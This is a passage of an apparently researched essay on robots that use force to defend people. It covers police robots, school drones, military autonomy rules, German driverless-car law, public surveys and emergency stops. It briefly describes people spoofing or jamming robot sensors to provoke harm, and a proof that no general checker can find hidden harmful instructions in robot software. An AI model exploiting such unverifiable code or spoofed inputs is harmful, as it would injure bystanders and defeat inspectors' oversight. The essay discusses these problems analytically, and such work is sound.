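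A robot can't reliably tell whether someone is attacking by checking for a weapon. Cooney and colleagues cite the philosopher Peter Asaro's warning that attackers can disguise weapons or use ordinary objects such as sticks and rocks. Most people holding a kitchen knife, meanwhile, are cooking. Asaro also wants special consideration for people who are deaf, blind or mentally ill. If a robot shouts at a deaf man to put down his knife and he keeps chopping onions, his failure to obey doesn't show that he is dangerous. Some harm, such as poisoning or a carer's slow neglect, doesn't look like an attack. A robot can also misread the results of its own movements. In San Francisco in 2023, a driverless Cruise car misjudged a collision and dragged the pedestrian it had hit.

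People may also mislead the robot on purpose. Cooney and colleagues suggest that some might fake an attack in front of a robot to see what it does. An attacker could pretend to give up, then attack again once the robot lets go. A woman who fears her partner's revenge might tell the robot that nothing is wrong. Criminals could jam the robot's sensors or feed them false signals, to make it hurt someone or to keep it from interfering.

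Staged attacks add false alarms and also undermine the figures that designers use to set the threshold. A false-alarm rate of 0.1%, measured in ordinary scenes, doesn't apply when a person can try one performance after another until the robot reacts. If a man learns that the robot responds to screams and raised blades, he can scream that a woman is attacking him and let her grab a knife. Designers can make this less rewarding by limiting how much force the robot uses, but they can't make it impossible without making the robot useless to real victims.

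### When better software would not help

No amount of skill is enough to read some situations correctly. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) show this with a series of trolley cases in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. In one, a trolley is on a safe track and a villain is about to switch it towards some workers. The only way to stop her is to shoot her, but she is changing her mind at that moment, so the shot would injure her for nothing. In another, she really is pulling the lever, but the person with the gun has no way of knowing that the switch has rusted solid and she can't move it.

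The formula needs correcting for cases like the rusted switch, where the shot would avert no harm even if the shooter were certain that the villain is trying to kill people (p = 1). A robot therefore has to estimate whether an attack will succeed as well as who is attacking. The man's knife might be blunt, or he might be about to drop it, and better reasoning would not supply facts that the robot's sensors can't detect.

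The paper's last case is stranger because all the facts are available. The villain, now an engineer, has written software to control the switch. A robot guard has her complete program and unlimited time to examine it. The guard should release her if the program is safe, and keep her in custody if any input would make it send a trolley towards workers. Englert and colleagues prove that no algorithm can make this decision correctly for every possible program.

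Their argument rests on the halting problem, which concerns whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. If someone had a checker that always answered this correctly, they could build a contrary program that takes any program as its input and uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own code. The contrary program runs for ever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. When it receives its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so a perfect checker can't exist. Englert and colleagues extend the result to whether a program will ever carry out a particular instruction, such as one that misdirects a trolley, even if the program is known to run quickly.

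The proof is sound, but it has little bearing on a knife attack, because the robot in the flat is not analysing a program. Even for programs, the proof only rules out a method that works for all of them. A checker can still give correct answers for many programs and report the rest as undecided. The researchers call the case artificial and make no claim about whether a human guard would do better.

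The proof matters more for the people who inspect the robot, because it rules out a general tool that could always determine whether any robot's software contains a hidden instruction to hurt someone. Engineers can avoid much of this difficulty by writing the software that controls force in a simple, restricted form that people can check, instead of trying to verify whatever a manufacturer delivers.

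### Robots that recover wounded soldiers

Retter (2024), in *Should military robots designed to evacuate injured soldiers from the battlefield*, makes one of the few detailed proposals for a robot that uses force under this kind of uncertainty. The laws of war forbid attacks on medics and the wounded, but soldiers sometimes attack them anyway, so medics may carry small arms to defend themselves and their patients. Engineers have developed robots that could carry casualties off the battlefield, such as the remotely operated Battlefield Extraction Assist Robot. Retter argues that future autonomous versions should also carry small arms.

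She wants such a robot to fire only when it is highly certain that it faces an unlawful attack. It should first speak to the people approaching and try non-lethal means, and use lethal force only as a last resort. Since a robot can survive more gunfire than a person, it could wait until somebody shoots at it, and could place itself between the shooter and the patient in the meantime. This builds on Arkin's argument that a machine can risk hesitating because it has no life to lose.

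The threshold is high partly because the permission is so narrow. A medic may not use force to avoid capture, to hold off an enemy advance or to stop enemy soldiers from checking that the medical work is genuine. Those soldiers may run towards the robot with rifles, shouting, much as attackers would. Smoke can blur the robot's view, and noise or emotion can confuse its speech recognition. If it fires on soldiers who only wanted to inspect it, it harms people who did nothing unlawful and may lose its protected status, which would leave its patients worse off than if it had been unarmed. Retter accepts that armies shouldn't arm these robots unless they can assure the robots' accuracy. She also notes that the duty to protect all patients equally could require a robot to fire on its own side.

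Waiting for the first shot is a good rule because a bullet is far better evidence than a shout, but it isn't conclusive. The shot may be a stray, or come from a soldier lawfully firing at troops nearby, or from one who didn't see the medical markings. Retter doesn't give a number for the certainty she has in mind. The formula would give about 0.9 or higher for lethal force with a heavy weight on innocent people.

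Her proposal is also less suited to the flat than to the battlefield. On the battlefield, a robot can shield a patient it is already carrying, which gains time with little loss of safety for the patient. When an attacker and a victim are pressed together, the robot can't get between them, and it may have no clear proof of the attack until the victim is wounded. In a home, the rule would work best in slower confrontations, such as when the man is still across the room.

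### When people misread the robot

People can also mistake a harmless robot for an attacker. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson, 2023) argues that American law would often allow them to defend themselves against it. State laws vary, but a person may generally use proportionate force if they reasonably believe that physical harm is imminent, even if they are wrong.

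In one hypothetical case, a delivery robot quietly follows someone walking home alone at night. Its software keeps a constant distance as a courtesy. The walker hears something behind them that neither catches up nor falls back, and when the robot speeds up to pass, they lash out. In another case, a legged robot bumps into someone at a blind corner and enters its "safe mode" by sitting down. Its designers meant this to look harmless, but the person has never seen a robot do it and can't tell what will happen next.

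People can show one another that they mean no harm more clearly than robots can. Zhu and colleagues cite *Rowe v. United States*, in which a man kicked another and then stepped back. The court treated the step back as a sign that he had left the fight, so he regained his right to defend himself when the other man came at him with a knife. No robot movement has such a settled meaning. Copying human manners may not be enough, since in one experiment people trusted a robot more when it approached quickly, but trusted a person more when they approached slowly. Zhu and colleagues think courts should for now accept a lower standard for reasonable fear of robots than of people.

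Proportionality is also easier to satisfy because a robot is property. A person may destroy it to avoid a fairly minor injury, and the robot has no right to protect itself. Zhu and colleagues recommend that companies say publicly that a person's physical safety always comes before the robot's. That is good advice for a delivery robot, whose destruction only costs somebody money, but it has an awkward consequence for robots that defend people, which they leave to later work.

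Suppose the robot has read the scene correctly and is twisting the knife out of the man's hand. The neighbour opens the door and sees a machine breaking someone's arm. Her fear for him is reasonable, and under the formula she needs very little certainty to act, because the harm H from hitting a robot with a chair is only the cost of the machine. But if she stops the robot, she frees the attacker. The robot could explain itself, but a robot that had made a terrible mistake would probably give the same explanation.

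## Where machines are already permitted to use force

Care robots may not twist knives out of people's hands, but people have already authorised other machines to use force. Police, schools and armies have each had to settle who decides at the moment of use and whom the machine may hurt. German legislators have settled similar questions for driverless cars because, although these cars don't attack people, they may be unable to avoid hitting someone.

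### Police

The best-known police case happened in Dallas on 8 July 2016. The evening before, Micah Johnson had shot and killed five police officers at a protest march, and police had cornered him in a college building. He told negotiators that he wanted to kill more officers and had planted bombs. After hours of talks and gunfire, police attached about half a kilogram of plastic explosive to the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, drove the robot close to him by remote control and killed him by detonating the explosive. The police chief, David Brown, had approved the plan, and a grand jury later declined to indict the officers.

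People made every decision here, and Johnson was plainly a legitimate target for force. It is less clear whether killing him was necessary at that moment. Brown said that the other options would have exposed his officers to grave danger. That is a good reason not to send officers down the corridor, but the police had a robot, so no officer had to go, and police who can hold a cordon safely can often wait or try tear gas. However, Johnson was still armed, and the police couldn't know whether the bombs were real.

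Unlike Dallas, where police improvised, San Francisco debated the use of lethal robots in advance, because California requires police to get approval from local elected officials for military-style equipment. On 29 November 2022 the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police kill with a robot when lives were in imminent danger and other force or de-escalation would not stop the threat. Only a few of the most senior officers could give the order. The police said they had no plans to fit robots with guns, but a robot could have carried explosives, as in Dallas. A week later, after protests, the board banned the practice for the time being and sent the question back to a committee.

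Opponents worried mainly about giving another weapon to a police force they already thought too aggressive towards poor people and minorities. The reversal had little to do with algorithms choosing whom to harm, because a person would have controlled the robot throughout and the policy's conditions for using force were close to those for a human officer.

The main international standard is the UN's *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials*, adopted in 1990. Officers may fire at people only against a grave danger, chiefly an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only when milder means are insufficient. They may kill intentionally only when strictly unavoidable in order to protect life. They must normally identify themselves and give a warning, with enough time for the person to obey it. The principles are not a treaty, and they were written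 for human officers.

The philosopher Peter Asaro (2016) argues in *Hands up, Don't Shoot!* that designers would struggle to build legal standards for the use of force into a robot. He uses the term "deadly design problem" for the choice between building violent force into a robot's behaviour and ruling it out. He accepts that a robot might learn to recognise raised hands, but much of the legal guidance is subtler than that. Since the Supreme Court's 1989 decision in *Graham v. Connor*, for example, American courts have asked whether an officer's force was reasonable from the viewpoint of an officer at the scene. The answer depends on what a trained person would notice and fear in that situation, and engineers have no agreed way to turn that judgement into a test that software could run.

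Asaro wants researchers to stop designing any robot that uses violent and lethal force against people. The legal difficulty alone does not justify going that far. If an officer steers the robot, a human still applies the legal standard, though through a camera and from a safe distance. An officer who is in no danger has less excuse for firing early, but also loses one of the usual reasons to hold back, which is the personal risk of using force.

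Most police robots do milder work. *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026) reports that American police now use drones and remotely piloted robots in emergencies to examine suspicious packages and send back video from fires and armed standoffs.

### Schools

In a few American schools, employees of a private company can now use force on an attacker while they are in another state. The company, Mithril Defense of Austin, Texas, sells a service called Campus Guardian Angel, which keeps small drones in boxes inside school buildings. Blad reported in May 2026 that eight schools in Florida and Georgia planned to try it with state money.

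Florida provided $557,000 for drones in three school districts. Tampa Bay 28's *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus* names the schools as Deltona High in Volusia County, Godby High in Leon County and Boyd Anderson High in Broward County, and reports that the state has since found money for three more districts. Georgia set aside about $550,000 for five schools. Federal money may follow, since a House of Representatives committee recommended in May letting schools spend some safety grants on "American-made, non-lethal drone systems".

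The launch slipped more than once. The Texas Tribune's *Photos* gave the end of March 2026 as the expected date for the Florida schools, and the company's chief executive, Justin Marston, later promised August. According to *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026), Deltona's system was live by mid-October, but at least five schools were still waiting for theirs to start operating. Deltona has 13 boxes with three drones each, in places such as the cafeteria, gym and auditorium. A company employee told Tampa Bay 28 that this first installation was never meant to protect the whole school.

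A drone launch usually begins when a staff member presses a panic button or raises the alarm on a phone. DroneXL's *Mithril Defense Puts Pepper-Gel Drones in High School Hallways*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that a camera with weapon-detection software can also trigger one. Pilots in Austin then fly the drones through the corridors, using a detailed 3D model of the building. The pilots include drone-racing competitors, some as young as 18, and former soldiers and police officers. Mithril Defense says that no AI operates the drones.

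The pilots work with a team. Straight Arrow's *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings* describes a control room where one person tracks the attacker, another picks the best camera views, and others talk to teachers and the police. The team includes a tactical commander, usually with experience of hostage rescues. One team member also has to find the school's own police officer. This matters because Deltona has armed staff, and an adult the pilot sees running with a gun in the first seconds could be a defender.

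*Three Florida school districts to test drones to protect against active shooters* (Prieur, 2025) describes the intended order of force. The drone sounds a siren while an operator tells the person to drop the gun and lie down. If that fails, the drone sprays pepper, and if the person still doesn't stop, it flies into them at 50 or 60 miles an hour. This sequence resembles the warning and gradual escalation in the UN principles. But in Dawn's *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026), a company director says that if somebody is already shooting people, the pilots go straight to pepper gel or ramming. That is defensible under the same principles, because officers may skip a warning if giving it would lead to deaths.

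Marston compares the impact to a blow from a baseball bat. According to Dawn, the drone weighs about two pounds, so at 60 miles an hour it carries roughly 325 joules, about two and a half times the energy of a fast baseball pitch. A blow like that to a child's head could do grave damage, though the company calls its methods non-lethal.

The police don't have a firm veto. DroneXL reports that the pilots reserve the right to act independently during an attack, though Marston says they defer to the police in most cases. Roebuck similarly says the company asks the police for permission to use force but won't wait for an answer. The school district can set narrower limits in advance, and Broward had not authorised pepper spray. The state pays and the district accepts the drones, but an employee of a private company more than a thousand miles away may make the final decision in an emergency.

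Marston told Straight Arrow that the company aims to respond in five seconds, reach the attacker in 15 and incapacitate them in 60. He argues that most mass shootings are over within two minutes, before the police can arrive. That is the best argument for the drones, and it would hold even if they only distracted the attacker. The evidence so far comes from drills and demonstrations. *Drones vs. active shooter* (Central Florida Public Media, 2026) describes one in which three drones circled a plastic dummy until an officer tackled it. Blad noted that, as of May, nobody had used the drones in a real school shooting. The timing also starts only when somebody raises the alarm, and the student who opened fire at Antioch High School finished shooting within 17 seconds.

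Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant, told Blad that the idea rests on mistaken assumptions about how shootings happen. Attackers move fast, and when several teachers press their buttons at once, it can be hard to tell where the attacker is. The drones can't get through a closed door unless a person opens it, although they carry spikes that can break some windows. Teachers close doors in a lockdown, so the drones may be most useful in the corridors and least useful to a class shut in a room with the gunman.

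Some people would rather spend the money on prevention. Marston replies that schools hold fire drills and still install sprinklers. The comparison supports having more than one precaution, but sprinklers have a long record of working, and one that goes off by mistake causes water damage, whereas a drone that attacks the wrong person may blind or concuss a pupil. The company acknowledges that its drones could injure students by accident, and DroneXL points out that no state has paid anyone to work out who would be liable.

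The drones have one advantage over the gun detectors whose false alarms have sent armed officers to schools. The pilot checks the alert with a new view from a camera that can move closer, instead of the image that caused it. The check is still hurried, because a pilot who takes 20 seconds to be sure has missed the company's target.

Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union, quoted by DroneXL, expects people to use force too often if they can do it remotely and at no risk to themselves. A school might first use drones against gunmen and later want them to break up a fist fight. No reports so far show this happening, but the service has barely begun. Concern about overuse has already stopped one project. In 2022 Axon, which makes Tasers, dropped a plan for Taser-carrying school drones after nine of the 12 members of its ethics board resigned over it.

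### War

Armed forces have gone furthest in letting machines choose targets. In the United States, the main rules are in the defence department's Directive 3000.09. This section describes the January 2023 version, which is current unless the department has replaced it very recently. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 required the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year.

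The directive allows autonomous weapons, but senior officials must approve most of them twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. Some systems are exempt, including those that defend a crewed ship or base against incoming missiles while an operator supervises. Commanders and operators must also be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security notes that this phrase has no formal definition, and that in 2016 American diplomats called it deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation.

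The vagueness matters in practice. In one of Just Security's examples, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks, but the formation scatters before the swarm arrives. It isn't clear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to it. An operator chose the original formation, but if the drones determine which scattered tanks belonged to it, much of the choice of targets has passed to them through steps that each look small, without anyone deciding to hand it over.

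The directive also requires designers to limit attacks to the time and area that the commander intended. A weapon that can't keep within those limits must end the attack or get input from an operator before continuing. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The department's AI principles, which the directive incorporates, require the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour.

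These requirements are sensible, but they don't guarantee that someone can call a weapon back in time. The Russian V2U munition can reportedly find and attack targets where jamming has cut off all control, which is much of its value to the people who launch it. American rules address part of this problem by forbidding semi-autonomous weapons that lose contact from picking targets no operator has selected. A fully autonomous weapon may pick its own targets, so when the link fails, its safety depends on limits that people set before launch.

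In Just Security's reading, the American armed forces don't currently have authority to deploy fully autonomous offensive weapons, though the Pentagon hasn't said so outright. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in a report that NDTV carried, that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. But the revised targeting doctrine states that the speed of war and the progress of America's rivals may require "completely autonomous systems". It calls for clear ethical guidelines on such systems but doesn't supply them. Suppliers can also try to impose limits, and in February 2026 the Pentagon clashed with the AI company Anthropic over the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

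International rules are still a long way off. Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, but the treaty's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate one. Instead, a group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

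The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries backed the move, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures. The convention works by consensus, so any one country can block a deal. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed beginning negotiations but did not succeed. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while campaigners called the mandate watered down. Both descriptions are fair, because the experts now have to produce a text, which is new, but states that don't want to be bound have made no concessions.

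The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the failure to agree on immediate negotiations. Anews reports that 163 states had supported a call for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and limits on other autonomous weapons. Under its proposal, a machine could still shoot down a missile by itself, but it could not choose a soldier to kill, even one who was about to kill somebody else. The proposal concerns war and would not bind a care company, but its reasoning would count against letting a robot in a flat choose to hurt the man with the knife.

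### Roads

A driverless car's software may determine who gets hurt in an unavoidable crash, although the car has no permission to attack anyone. Germany has unusually explicit rules about this.

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. The rules put human life before animals and property, so a car should hit a parked van if that will spare a pedestrian. When every option endangers people, the software may not distinguish between those people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. The commission thought nobody could write a standard answer to a true dilemma, such as a choice between one life and another. It forbade weighing victims against each other, but said general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable.

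It is possible to hold both of those last two positions, although they seem to conflict. A manufacturer that tunes its brakes and steering to cause fewer injuries lowers the risk to people on the road before anyone knows who will be in a crash, whereas a car that counts the people in front of it and steers at the smaller group selects who will be hit. This distinction weakens once software can do the counting in a fraction of a second, because the tuning and the choice may then be the same code.

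The commission added that people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who don't. A car therefore may not mount the pavement and kill a pedestrian to save its passengers. This rule resembles the constitutional court's 2006 reasoning about passengers on a hijacked airliner, and it is the clearest limit on lesser-evil harm in any of these settings.

Since 2021, section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act has required cars with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If every option would cause some harm, the system must consider the importance of what would be harmed and give human life the highest priority. If every option would endanger human lives, the system may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics.

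The section doesn't mention the number of people at risk, so it leaves open whether a car may endanger one person instead of five. It is also unclear about fault. The planner by Geisslinger and colleagues could give less weight to somebody who had created the danger, for instance by running a red light. Running a red light is an action, not a trait like age, so the ban on personal characteristics doesn't obviously cover it. A court might still object that camera footage is poor evidence of guilt.

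A federal authority approves the vehicle, and another authority approves the area where it may drive. The law also requires a "technical supervisor" who can deactivate the car remotely and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. The supervisor can help a car that has stopped in front of an obstacle. But a collision usually takes a second or two, so the people who wrote the software and the officials who approved it decide what the car does in a crash.

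### Whom each machine may hurt

| Setting | Who authorises force or risk | Who decides at the moment | Harm to attackers | Harm to uninvolved people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police robot in Dallas | Police chief | Officers at the controls | Yes, including killing | Not as a target |
| School drones | State, district and company | Remote pilots | Yes, with pepper gel or by ramming | Not as a target, though accidents are possible |
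| American weapons | Defence department and commanders | An operator, or the weapon within set limits | Yes, and enemy soldiers generally | Yes, as a side effect that is not excessive |
| German driverless cars | Legislators and vehicle authorities | Software | No rule for attackers | Only when a crash is unavoidable |

The law of war permits force beyond defensive harm in two ways. Soldiers may attack sleeping enemy soldiers who pose no immediate threat, because the enemy's status as soldiers makes them lawful targets, whatever each is doing. A commander may also order an attack that is expected to kill civilians, provided their deaths would not be excessive compared with the military advantage. Both permissions apply whether a person or a machine selects the target. The police and school rules contain no similar permissions. A police officer who blew up a bystander to reach a gunman could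 not justify it by the value of killing the gunman.

Software can make the final choice in war and on the road, which are also the settings where the rules account for harm to uninvolved people. This is probably because battles and crashes often happen too fast for a person to decide and leave no option that is safe for everybody, not because legislators trust machines with the harder cases. Where people have more time, or think they do, they keep a person at the controls and permit force only against attackers.

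None of these settings matches the case of a care robot that defends the woman by itself. Its target would be an attacker, as in the schools, but its software would have to make the decision, as in the car, because nobody in a control room could react in time. The German rules make no provision for attackers, and the school rules rely on a pilot to recognise them, so neither would help the robot deal with the man.

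## What the public accepts

Legislatures would have to write new rules to let care robots defend people, and the public would have some say over those rules. Researchers have asked ordinary people about robots that use force. Some studies show a robot stopping an attacker, which is defensive harm. Others describe a robot that could kill one innocent worker to save several, which is lesser-evil harm.

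### Eight animated attacks

The survey closest to the case in the flat comes from Cooney and colleagues. *Robot Self-defense* (Duarte, Shiomi and colleagues, 2022) first studied opinion in Japan, and Cooney and colleagues' later paper added American respondents. Respondents watched eight animations in random order, each eight seconds long. In each one, a defender arrives and stops an attack on a victim. Respondents then rated whether they could accept the defender's actions, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers analysed answers from 299 people in Japan and 249 in the United States.

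| Defender | Attacker | Which country accepted it more |
|---|---|---|
| Person who pushes | Person using non-lethal force | United States |
| Humanoid robot that pushes | Person using non-lethal force | United States |
| Driverless car that pushes | Person using non-lethal force | United States |
| Person who pushes | Humanoid robot using non-lethal force | No significant difference |
| Humanoid robot that pushes | Humanoid robot using non-lethal force | No significant difference |
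| Humanoid robot with a firearm | Person using lethal force | United States |
| Humanoid robot that pushes | Person using lethal force | Japan |
| Humanoid robot that disarms the attacker | Person using lethal force | Japan |

Most people accepted most of these robots. The average rating fell below neutral only when Japanese respondents judged the car. In both Japan and the United States, people were least willing to accept the car and the robot with a firearm, and most willing to accept a robot that used non-lethal force against a lethal attack. Japanese respondents preferred a human defender to a robot that did the same thing, while Americans showed no significant preference.

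Japanese respondents also rated the humanoid robot's push more highly when the attacker was using lethal force. That fits proportionality, since the push is easier to justify when it prevents a death. Proportionality can't explain the low rating for the firearm, because that attacker was using lethal force too. Necessity may explain it better. Many respondents had already watched a robot disarm the same kind of attacker, so they had reason to think shooting him was unnecessary. In a real fight, though, the robot might fail to disarm him. No animation shows a person shooting an attacker, so the survey can't separate a dislike of armed robots from a dislike of shooting.

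The differences between the countries may partly reflect who answered. About 69% of the American participants were men, compared with 48% of the Japanese, and the Americans were about six years younger on average. Cooney and colleagues note that men tend to be more favourable towards firearms and the use of force. The researchers also excluded anyone who skipped questions or gave all eight animations the same rating, which removed 58 of 307 Americans but only 5 of 304 Japanese. Many of the 58 were probably clicking through to collect their payment, but a person who believed that anyone or anything may stop an attacker could also have given the same rating eight times.

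A bigger limitation is that the animations always make clear who is attacking whom, and the defence always works. No participant saw a robot knock over a bystander or injure someone who was trying to help. Cooney and colleagues leave several such cases to later research, including fights with no clear attacker, attacks the victim provoked, and robots that try to help and fail.

The ratings also don't show whether people would judge a robot differently if a person controlled it. Earlier research suggests that they might. In one study, people felt more secure with a remotely operated robot, even though they accepted that machines can make fewer mistakes than people. A respondent who imagined a police officer at the controls may therefore have given the humanoid robot a higher rating than one who imagined software making the decision.

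### Robots that guard and give orders

People's answers also depend on where the robot works. Cooney and colleagues describe a study in which Gallimore and colleagues showed an online sample a video of a large autonomous robot guarding a security checkpoint. The robot used only a strobe light, a very mild form of force, but participants still preferred it in a military setting to a public one. Women judged it more competent and more benevolent than men did, and were more willing to have one at a hospital or on a college campus. So men aren't necessarily more favourable towards every robot that uses force, even if they are more favourable towards firearms.

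Watching a robot confront somebody else is also different from being the person it confronts. *Robot Peacekeepers*, published by HDIAC, a US defence department information centre, describes three years of experiments funded by the US Air Force. Participants walked through a simulated market on a screen and bought items from 18 stalls. Along the way, robots armed with non-lethal weapons told them to hand over personal belongings. The team tested 153 people from the United States, China, Japan and Israel in the first year, and 140 from all of these countries except Israel in the later years.

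Americans and Chinese generally obeyed most often. People took longer to decide when the robot was on an offensive patrol, had a lethal weapon in reserve, or carried pepper spray instead of a taser, though they trusted it more with pepper spray. They also trusted robots that looked human more than those that looked like machines.

People may obey an armed robot without accepting it. A shopper might give up her bag because she is afraid of the taser, or because it isn't really her bag. The researchers recruited partly through participants' own contacts and ran some sessions in cafes and churches, so the comparisons between countries are uncertain. Compliance still matters for the robot in the flat, which may be able to avoid force if the man drops his knife when told to. But a shopper's obedience to a robot in a game is weak evidence of what a man would do in the middle of a knife attack.

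### Blame for acting and for standing by

Other experiments use a version of the trolley case set in a coal mine. A train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and will crash into a wall. A repairman, or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot", can switch it onto a side track, where it would kill one miner. Participants learn what the repairman or robot chose and then judge that choice.

*May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* reports one such experiment, which Scheutz, Malle and their colleagues described in 2015. When the repairman diverted the train, 49% of participants thought he had acted wrongly, but only 13% thought so when the robot did it. When the repairman left the train on its course, 15% thought he was wrong, compared with 30% for the robot. The participants therefore seemed to expect a robot to sacrifice one person for four, but to prefer that a human did not.

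Later work supports a weaker version of this finding. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) ran nearly the same experiment with Japanese participants. They then tested people in both countries on a harder case, in which saving the four miners meant opening a chute and dropping one worker onto the tracks. The table gives the average blame, rated on a slider from none to the maximum.

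| Experiment | Robot acts | Person acts | Robot stands by | Person stands by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2015 | 40 | 60 | 29 | 12 |
| Japan, same dilemma | 36 | 38 | 30 | 22 |
| Japan and United States, chute | 42 | 41 | 24 | 14 |

The large gap in blame for acting, 60 for the person against 40 for the robot, disappeared in the later experiments, but in all three, people blamed the robot more than the person for standing by. Komatsu and colleagues report the same pattern across a series of American studies with more than 3,000 participants in total, although the average effect was small. An earlier Japanese study, which used different methods, did not find it. In the chute experiment, the difference was clear in Japan but too small to be statistically significant among the Americans alone. The finding has held up fairly well in two countries, which is still limited evidence for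 claims about people in general.

In every row of the table, people blamed the robot more for acting than for standing by, so a manufacturer that only wanted to avoid blame would build a robot that left the train alone. The findings therefore don't show that the public wants robots to sacrifice one person for several.

Opinions about what the robot was allowed to do were also less settled than the 2015 results suggested. The researchers asked for these opinions before revealing the robot's choice. In the chute experiment, 55% of Americans thought the robot was allowed to open the chute, and nearly the same share, 57%, thought a person was. In Japan, 51% thought the robot was allowed to and 40% thought a person was. Komatsu and colleagues had predicted a difference in Japan because people there tend to keep the same social relationships for longer, which might make it harder to accept one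 person sacrificing another. They did not test that explanation directly.

Their explanation for the blame is more useful for thinking about the flat. People may find it easy to imagine why a repairman would hesitate to kill someone, and so forgive him, but hard to imagine what a robot's hesitation would be like. In Thomson's terms, they may excuse the person but not the machine. If the same is true of attacks, people would forgive a neighbour who froze at the sight of the knife more readily than a care robot that stood two metres away and did nothing. This is a guess, because the miner who dies in these experiments threatens nobody, which makes him like the elderly neighbour on the stairs rather than the man with the knife.

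Some participants rejected the idea that anyone could judge a robot morally. They wrote, for example, that it was just a machine, or blamed its designers. In the chute experiment, about 25% of the Americans and 19% of the Japanese who read about a robot answered this way, and the researchers left them out of the main comparison. This makes sense if the aim is to learn how people blame robots, but the figures then cover only people willing to judge a robot morally, and might well exclude those who agree with Sparrow that nobody can sensibly punish a machine.

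The wording of the story also changed the results. Scheutz and Malle gave 199 people a version in which the train slows down because it hits the single miner, so his death is the means of saving the others. The difference between judgements of the robot and the human then disappeared. Overall, 36% thought it wrong to divert the train and 16% thought it wrong not to. People may object to using someone as a means whether a human or a robot does it. If so, they disagree with Talbot and colleagues, who argue that this constraint does not apply to robots. But the new version also emphasised that the four miners would be saved, which could also have affected the answers, and Scheutz and Malle concede that some readers of the 2015 story may already have seen the miner's death as a means.

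### What public approval can justify

These opinions should be taken seriously because authorising a robot to use force is a public decision about risks to other people, including visitors to the flat who never agreed to them. Cooney and colleagues point out that the public controls the vote on whether to use such systems. San Francisco's board reversed its policy on lethal police robots within a week, after people protested. A policy the public rejects may also fail in practice, since a frightened neighbour could attack a robot that is defending someone.

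Surveys may be most useful for choosing how a robot should help, once there is a case for letting it help. Cooney and colleagues end with an imagined attack in 2044, in a country that has decided cars should not use force. A driverless car gets between a woman and an armed man, sounds an alarm and calls the police, but doesn't push him. When he grabs her, the building's humanoid caretaker robot pushes him back and holds him until the police take over its controls. This arrangement would suit the Japanese respondents, who disliked the car and liked gentle defence by a humanoid.

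A person's right not to be injured doesn't depend on public approval. If a robot breaks the wrist of a man who was trying to help, he has the same complaint whether 20% or 90% of the public approved of such robots. Germany's elected parliament passed a law allowing hijacked airliners to be shot down, and the constitutional court still struck it down. The people who approve may also not be the people at risk. Cooney and colleagues worry that robot owners might come mostly from some economic or ethnic groups, such as rich white people, and that robots could add to violence and inequality. They note that violent crime rose in the United States after states expanded the right to self-defence, though they think unarmed robots might not have the same effect.

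Approval can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with whether the force is justified. In Scheutz and Malle's experiment, 14% of people who judged the repairman first thought he was wrong to stand by, compared with 35% of those who had just judged a robot that stood by. In the market simulation, a human appearance increased trust. A company could therefore make its care robot more acceptable by giving it a friendlier face, without reducing the number of people it injures by mistake.

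Public disapproval has the same weakness. If a car could safely block an attacker, it would be hard to justify to the victim leaving it parked because survey respondents disliked the idea. Strong opposition is still a reason for a government to wait, because allowing such robots would impose a risk that people have refused. Approval would count for more if respondents knew how often such a robot might injure innocent people, but Cooney and colleagues did not ask them about mistakes.

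## How an emergency stop works, and when stopping is itself dangerous

In the animated attacks, no robot pushed the wrong person. If the robot in the flat did, the obvious remedy would be to press its red stop button. Engineers know how to make these buttons very reliable, and a reliable button is usually enough for a factory saw, because a saw is safe once it stops moving. But some robots need power to stay upright and could fall if the button cut it, and a robot carrying someone can hurt them by letting go or by failing to let go.

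### From the button to the motors

If the neighbour presses the button, it latches and stays down after she takes her hand away. In a typical design, current flows through two pairs of contacts inside the button. Pressing it forces both pairs apart, which interrupts the current and stops the robot. A cut wire has the same effect, so the robot doesn't keep running with a button that no longer works.

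The two circuits lead to a safety controller, usually separate from the computer that plans the robot's movements. The controller stops the robot if either circuit opens, so one stuck contact can't disable the button. If only one circuit opens, something has broken, and the controller blocks a restart until somebody repairs the fault.

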